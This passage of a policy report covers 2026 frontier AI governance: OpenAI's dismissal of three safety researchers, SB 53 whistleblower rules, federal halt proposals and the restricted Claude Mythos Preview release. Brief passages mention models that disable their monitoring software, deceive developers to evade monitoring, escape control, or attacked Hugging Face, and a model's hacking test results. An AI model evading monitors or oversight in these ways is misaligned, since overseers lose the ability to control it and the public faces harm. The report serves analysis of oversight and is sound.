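In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. It denied that safety concerns had played any part and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

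OpenAI hasn't shown that any of the three researchers leaked a secret. All three deny it, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. But the researchers haven't shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work either. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person. But the reasons could also have differed because the investigation searched three phones and found a different problem on each.

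The subject of the leak fits both explanations. People campaigning against designs that hide a model's reasoning had a motive to expose one, but managers who wanted to use such a design also had a motive to get rid of the campaigners. The deleted messages might have helped show which explanation is right. Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

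*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on model development until there was independent oversight.

### When does talking to an evaluator become a leak?

Outside evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who knew which logs existed could have told METR on the first day about the gaps in the Hugging Face records. But that engineer may also know design details that a rival would value. Anthropic withholds its model designs even from METR's embedded staff, so OpenAI is not unusual in guarding its own.

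Sometimes the evaluator needs to know the secret itself. If a new design lets a model reason for much longer before it writes anything down, an evaluator has to know about it to judge whether monitoring still works. But a competitor who found out would learn that the technique is worth trying. A company can manage this conflict by deciding in advance which employees may discuss which subjects, with whom, and on what recorded channel. Korbak has called for clear rules of this kind.

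OpenAI says its policies were clear. According to the researchers' letter, as reported by Financial Express, the company was still developing internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If the letter is right, other staff will have learned from the dismissals to avoid anything that might be prohibited, because they can't tell where the limits are. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, and nobody has measured the effect. Measuring it would be difficult because evaluators don't know which conversations employees have avoided.

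### What California's law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these disclosures since January 2026. It bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The act, as published by FindLaw, defines both terms narrowly. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

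*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees qualify for its whistleblower protections. Other employees can still report violations of the act under California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies could often work out who made a report, and that the act does not explicitly forbid them to try.

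Suppose a researcher in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model sometimes disables the software monitoring it. OpenAI has disclosed two cases of this kind, so the example is realistic. Her managers plan to give the model wider access inside the company next week. Whether the law protects her depends on four things:

1. **Her contract.** She has to be an employee. A contractor who ran the same test would probably have no protection.
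2. **Her job.** If she works on monitoring, she is probably a covered employee. If she builds coding tools and noticed the problem by chance, a court might have to decide.
3. **The danger.** The act covers development and internal use, so it does not matter that the model is unreleased. But she needs reasonable cause to connect the disabled monitor to an incident on the scale the act requires. A risk to 40 people is too small.
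4. **The recipient.** She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The act does not explicitly protect her if she goes to a journalist, and a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority.

She may have an easier route if the company's published framework requires an alignment test before wider internal use and her managers skipped it. Skipping the test could violate the act, and any employee could report the violation to a government agency without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

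If the company then dismissed her, she would have to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under the provisions on FindLaw, the court could restrain the company during the case and make it pay her legal fees if she won. These protections are useful, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI, so the researcher might keep her job without changing the company's plans for the model.

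The three OpenAI researchers would have difficulty claiming protection under the same rules. METR and Redwood are not on the list of recipients. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who probably do qualify, but a general warning about designs that hide reasoning may not be specific enough to be protected. If a court accepted that protected warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

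The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people by protecting contractors and former employees as well as current ones. They could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic has included whistleblower protection in its own draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

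### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees take less risk when they speak together, and less still when their managers join them. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

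The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Despite that headline, the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

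Because the request was modest, people with quite different views could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that staff expected AI research to accelerate, but weak evidence that they wanted to slow it immediately.

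The letter's clearest effect was on how executives talked. Altman said that week that companies might have to "pace" development, and Amodei used the same word in the title of his September essay. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, and the breach had already given both men a reason to raise the subject. In early September, before Amodei's essay came out, Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic in protest, with a widely shared warning that AI could threaten humanity.

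An effect on government is harder to find. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to slow down or stop. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, before the letter appeared, and Congress had not passed it by late November.

### Does staff pressure favour safety?

Wiblin argues that staff pressure works because companies fear losing the people they need. The reversal over non-disparagement terms supports him, and so does an older case. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. The victory was not permanent, since Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025.

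The largest show of staff power at a frontier developer overturned a check on its CEO. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back after it had fired him. The publication Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo and two others known for their safety concerns appear not to have signed the staff letter. Those who signed had several reasons, including a pending share sale that was at stake.

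Shares give staff a reason to dislike delay. If an engineer owns $3 million in shares and a long delay lowers the price by 10%, the engineer loses $300,000, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is spread across everyone. A slowdown that binds every company is less threatening, because rivals can't use it to catch up. That difference may help explain why so many people signed the July letter while so few have publicly refused to work on a model.

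Some people act against their financial interest. Todor Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Staff who can sell their shares can also better afford to resign, although they still give up any shares they have not yet earned.

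Resignations may make a company less cautious over time, because the most worried people tend to leave first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that gives safety-minded researchers another place to work, but it also competes with OpenAI at the frontier. Employees may also lose their bargaining power, because it depends on their being hard to replace and both companies are trying to automate their research.

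## What can governments require, and what can they stop?

Employees can warn officials about a dangerous model, but a warning only helps if the officials have the power to act on it. Governments have seven main powers over a frontier developer, listed here in rough order of strength:

1. **Require publication.** The company has to tell the public how it manages dangerous capabilities, as California's SB 53 requires.
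2. **Require incident reports.** The company has to tell officials when something goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act will give it 72 hours.
3. **Require an audit.** An outsider checks the company's work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require this of large developers every year.
4. **Inspect.** Officials or their experts examine the model themselves, as the European Commission can for models on the EU market.
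5. **Fine.** The company pays for breaking a rule.
6. **Block release.** The Commission can require a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.
7. **Stop training or internal deployment.** The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary do this in an emergency.

The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones, because officials can't stop a model they have never heard of.

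### The laws already passed

The European and American laws identify the most powerful models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The table compares three of these laws with the White House Accord, which has no legal force.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Internal deployment | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; the strictest duties generally start above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect weights, report serious incidents | Largely outside the Act until the model reaches the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
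| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Framework must cover it; company sends the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
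| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from January 2027 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty | None | Signed in September 2026 |

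The EU's code of practice explains how a company can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grouped it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, all of which Anthropic had supported.

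Europe's penalties are much larger than California's. The maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace, so the fine would have little financial effect. A European fine of 3 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. A company could still take SB 53 seriously, because a lawsuit by the state attorney general would embarrass it and could reveal internal documents. But the European fine is large enough to affect a commercial decision even without publicity.

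Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but the government cannot take a company to court for ignoring it. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations had asked Senate leaders in a letter for binding government standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

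### A dangerous model that only employees can use

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model in December 2026 and finds that it can break into well-protected hospital networks without human help. Three hundred of the company's engineers already use the model in their daily work.

**Who must be told?** SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but an alarming test result does not by itself count as one. It could count if, for example, the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Otherwise, the company would describe the danger in its next summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, which might be three months away. From January, New York's new AI office would receive similar reports. The European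 Commission would normally receive the company's report on the model only when the company was ready to offer the model in Europe.

**Who may inspect?** SB 53 creates no inspectors. California's attorney general could investigate a suspected violation and demand documents, although he says doing so yielded little from OpenAI. An auditor appointed under the Accord might see the test results if the company chose to include them in the audit. The Commission has strong powers to examine models, but it normally could not use them on this one before release.

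**Who can stop its use?** The company's management and board can. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a halt, although the attorney general could seek a fine if the company had broken its own published framework. A state could also ask a court for an order under laws not written specifically for AI. In October, thezvi reported that eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until OpenAI had adequate safeguards. They also wanted to stop it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it could ensure that such models shared human values. A court might well hesitate to grant requests this broad.

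The federal government has no law designed for this case, but it might find one written for another purpose, as it did in June.

### How Washington suspended two of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic halted access to two of its models. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes them as the company's most advanced, and thezvi names Fable 5 as one of them. Anthropic attributed the halt to restrictions under US export controls, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

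Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. It can also cover technology that reaches foreign nationals inside the United States, which may explain why a restriction on exports led to a general loss of access. The law's main purpose is to keep sensitive technology from adversaries. It does not specify how to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, or what the developer must fix to make its model available again.

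Customers went without the models for almost three weeks, but any lasting damage to Anthropic's sales did not stop its revenue from more than doubling that quarter. thezvi argues that the suspension permanently damaged relations with American allies and confidence in American technology. Nobody has measured this, though a foreign bank that built its software on Claude would have learned that the US government could cut off its access.

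The suspension shows that the federal government can quickly stop a model that is already on sale. It is much weaker evidence of what the government can do about an unreleased model. Export controls could perhaps apply to one if foreign nationals on the company's staff were using it, but officials would have to know it existed.

### Four proposals for a federal law

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by the start of December 2026. These were the main proposals for regulating the largest developers:

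| Proposal | Who checks the model | Who can block it | Internal use | State laws | Status on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations that the government licenses | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Covered | Original bill overrides states in three areas; proposed revision keeps stricter laws | In the House, with a rewrite under way |
| Senate draft | Government auditors | The government; company could challenge it in court | Reports mention only blocking releases | Overrides states on certain risks | Talks had stalled by late September |
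| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators on a government register, whom the company can pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Covered | Overrides states in three areas and stops them from suspending models | Anthropic promised to revise it |
| Amodei's November outline | Government or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Regulators | Covered, along with training | States largely free to adopt stricter rules | Not yet a bill |

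Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft they had released in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) called that draft potentially the first comprehensive federal regime for AI.

The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, and auditors would check every year whether they followed it. For "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, a licensed organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when staff used the model internally. Judging the framework itself matters because a company can fully comply with a weak one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And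 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Senate draft came from John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft's central idea as a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, which would largely determine how strict the law was. The talks had stalled by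 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins will have to be reintroduced.

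Trump is the largest obstacle. In September he indicated that existing powers were enough and that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes his claim that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

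A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Models that speed up AI research already exist, so the ban could affect current systems unless the bill's other criteria exclude them.

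### What Anthropic asked Congress for

In June, Anthropic proposed a framework for federal law based partly on aviation safety. Outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill to put this framework into law, which Anthropic had been circulating privately.

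Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if all of the following were true:

- The danger was foreseeable and imminent.
- It threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department had persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to order the halt.

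Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. According to Calvin, quoted by thezvi, the department would also have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the disaster.

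This would make the hospital model very hard to stop. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which is much faster than a quarterly summary. But a model that can attack hospitals does not create an imminent danger just because 300 engineers use it to write software. The department might not be able to win its case until the model had escaped or somebody had begun to misuse it. The FRONTIER Act shares some of this weakness because it also requires an imminent risk, but the secretary could issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

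Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the figures mainly to define which disasters a company must plan for and report. A threshold that works for planning can be too high for intervention, because a government that waits until 50 deaths are imminent has very little time to act. thezvi notes that the Hugging Face breach would not have met the threshold. In response to a related criticism, Cimino said the draft requires companies to report any model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Under the draft, then, officials would presumably have heard about the Hugging Face breach but could not have stopped the model.

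The draft's rules for evaluators were also weak. They let evaluators certify their own qualifications and accept payment from the companies they checked, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models later, so only Congress could strengthen the standards if they proved too weak.

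Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall and credited Anthropic with proposing a bill when other developers had not. He thought the draft's provisions on evaluators' access to information improved on the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim praised its security rules. The draft also allowed a judge to halt internal use, which even thezvi, who found the draft unacceptable, considered a big improvement on earlier rules.

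Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers, but also wanted safeguards against abuse of that power. He agreed that the standard should not be impossible to meet. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would revise the wording on state laws and was working on requirements for evaluators and ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Cimino also described the text as an early translation of the June framework that left out some of what Anthropic wanted. That is a reasonable excuse for gaps, but it doesn't explain why the text includes detailed obstacles to blocking a model.

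### Amodei's stronger outline

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed much stricter rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, and regulators could block either step. Under these rules, the developer of the hospital model would have had to assess it before the 300 engineers got access. The rules would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

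Under his proposal, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve later ones. If a company finishes a major model every 110 days, each model could help with research for 20 days before its successor is ready under a 90-day wait, or for 50 days under a 60-day wait. If AI sped up research until a new generation took only four weeks, a 60-day wait would keep researchers at least two generations behind the newest model. The rule would therefore restrain companies most when research was moving fastest, which is when people would most need time to study each model. But someone would have to define "significantly greater", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

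Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, who thinks the waits are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Bullock liked most of the outline but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. The leaked draft was the only federal bill he knew Anthropic had supported, and it contained few of these ideas. He suggested that someone write the bill Amodei described, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities, and the new Congress will probably test that promise in 2027.

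### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These subjects cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate other subjects, such as protecting children.

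On 19 November, Trahan proposed that federal law should instead be a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, it would override a state's 15-day deadline under either approach. A state could keep a 24-hour deadline under a floor, but not under the original bill. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 24 hours but only for the worst incidents, because a court might have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

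The technology industry wants a single set of national rules. CCIA, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on his assumptions. CCIA's count includes AI bills of every kind, while laws on frontier developers are far fewer and closely resemble each other. Complying with three similar laws is a nuisance but hardly a serious obstacle for a company with billions in revenue.

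Anthropic's draft went further than the original FRONTIER Act because it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would leave the public less protected than existing law does. The eight states suing OpenAI, for instance, might have lost their chance to seek a halt on those grounds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this test. Cimino pointed out that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it also limits the states. That was a stronger argument for compromise in October, before Democrats won both chambers.

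The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

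EPIC's objection is strong because a president's order to his own departments cannot repeal a state law. But pressure can work without legal authority. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader, calling a Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

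### Do large companies want rules that keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Some critics accuse leading AI companies of supporting expensive rules because newcomers can't afford them. In the newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx notes that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act. amuseonx worries most about a shortage of licensed assessors. If few organisations qualified and an appointment took nine months to get, a growing company could run out of money while it waited, even though no official had refused it anything.

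This is a real danger, particularly for a company that has just become large enough for the rules to apply. But the newsletter also acknowledges that small developers would be exempt from the licensing system. Only very large developers would need licensed assessors, and a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford them. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine the market for assessors every year. Anthropic's June framework would likewise have exempted small developers, according to Baker Botts. To fall under it, a company would have to train very large models and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion.

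Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that Amodei's proposal could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They argue that approving models one at a time will fail because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. The 2026 proposals offer more evidence that companies are seeking weak rules than that they are seeking rules that burden smaller rivals. Anthropic's draft would have done little to burden a small rival, but it would have let the largest companies choose and pay their evaluators without requiring those evaluators to meet an official standard.

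Government licensing of evaluators would help screen out weak ones, but it could worsen a shortage of evaluators because every requirement reduces the number who qualify. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather the government review the most advanced models itself. That would prevent companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would give the administration more power.

### A weak state or a vindictive one?

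Critics of the leaked draft mainly feared that the government would be too weak to stop a dangerous model. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of an administration that could stop the company whenever it liked. Events in 2026 gave both fears some basis. No American official had a power designed to halt the models that attacked Hugging Face. But the administration had already used other powers against Anthropic, first in what a judge found was probably unlawful retaliation and then in the June suspension.

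A president can also pressure a company without having any formal power over it. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance urged Nvidia's directors in November to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so. Nvidia sells chips abroad under licences from the Commerce Department. Most of these proposals would also give that department the power to block models.

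A wrongful two-week halt could cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in sales if it removed products that bring in half of the company's revenue, which was about $184 million a day in the third quarter. That is roughly the amount of damage at which Anthropic's own draft would let the government intervene. A president could benefit from the power without using it, since the threat of a halt might persuade a company to drop its limits on military use. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency powers because they distrust the executive.

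But Anthropic's draft probably would not have protected the company from a repeat of what happened in June. According to press reports, the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, a hostile president could have ignored the new procedure and used those powers again, while an administration acting in good faith would have had to meet the strict new standard.

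A better safeguard would depend on what the government wants to stop. Halting internal use of a model disrupts relatively little at first, because engineers can go back to the previous model for a week. A dangerous model left running could do irreversible harm in that week, so it makes sense for the order to take effect immediately and for a judge to review it within days. Mistakenly halting a product that thousands of businesses rely on does much more damage, so a quick hearing beforehand is more reasonable unless the danger is extreme.

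In both cases, the law could require a written finding from an independent evaluator, so that officials could not act on a political grievance alone. The order could expire unless a judge renewed it. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since it combines emergency orders with later review. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against models already on sale, or a president could use those controls to avoid all these safeguards.

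## How do access and disclosure decisions give society time to prepare?

A company that has built a dangerous model can limit who uses it and warn the public without waiting for a government to order a halt. Both steps use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can prepare defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists several such practices among its members. In staged deployment, a company opens a model to more people over time. In tiered access, it gives some users more of the model's abilities than others. It can also share information and tools with outside defenders.

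In cybersecurity, much of the work falls to software maintainers, who look after a program's code and have to find its flaws and write fixes. Hospitals have to install those fixes and practise working without their computers. Operators of power and water networks may have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can change a control system. Public agencies have to protect their own systems and warn organisations that haven't noticed the danger. All of them depend on the maintainers, so a slow fix leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

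### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training on security tasks. In a month of tests, it found thousands of flaws that Anthropic considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash servers remotely. OpenBSD's developers soon fixed it, but 99% of the flaws the model found were still unfixed.

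If Anthropic had released the model at that point, attackers could have used it to find the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in a post on his blog, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the first partners. About 50 organisations took part at the start. Anthropic had held the model back since February, so more than a month of the time available for preparation had passed before it announced the programme.

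The partners received a very capable model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 6 of 10 attempts, the partners' version completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

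### What the defenders found and repaired

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

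Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Finding flaws there turned out to be much easier than repairing them:

| Stage, by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
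| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for the raw reports. Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

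Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool that ran on a model already available to the public. They did not have to explain each flaw to a volunteer and wait for a reply.

These figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the programme look successful. However, independent security firms did most of the checking, and about nine in ten of the flaws they examined were real. Anthropic also reported a low number of patches, which does not make the programme look successful. The low number suggests that by May open-source projects needed more people to write and test repairs, and that giving the model to more people who only searched for flaws would have lengthened the queue of unrepaired flaws.

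### Who had to wait

Power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among the first partners. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including some from these industries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best available tools, so at most about one in a thousand of those who needed them had access.

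Starting with large software companies made sense because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits without using Mythos Preview itself. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed the flaw. But hospitals also run specialist programs and old equipment that no large technology company maintains, and power companies have their own control systems.

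Organisations outside the programme could still learn from the partners' findings, although confidentiality agreements at first limited what partners could share. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed these limits in May.

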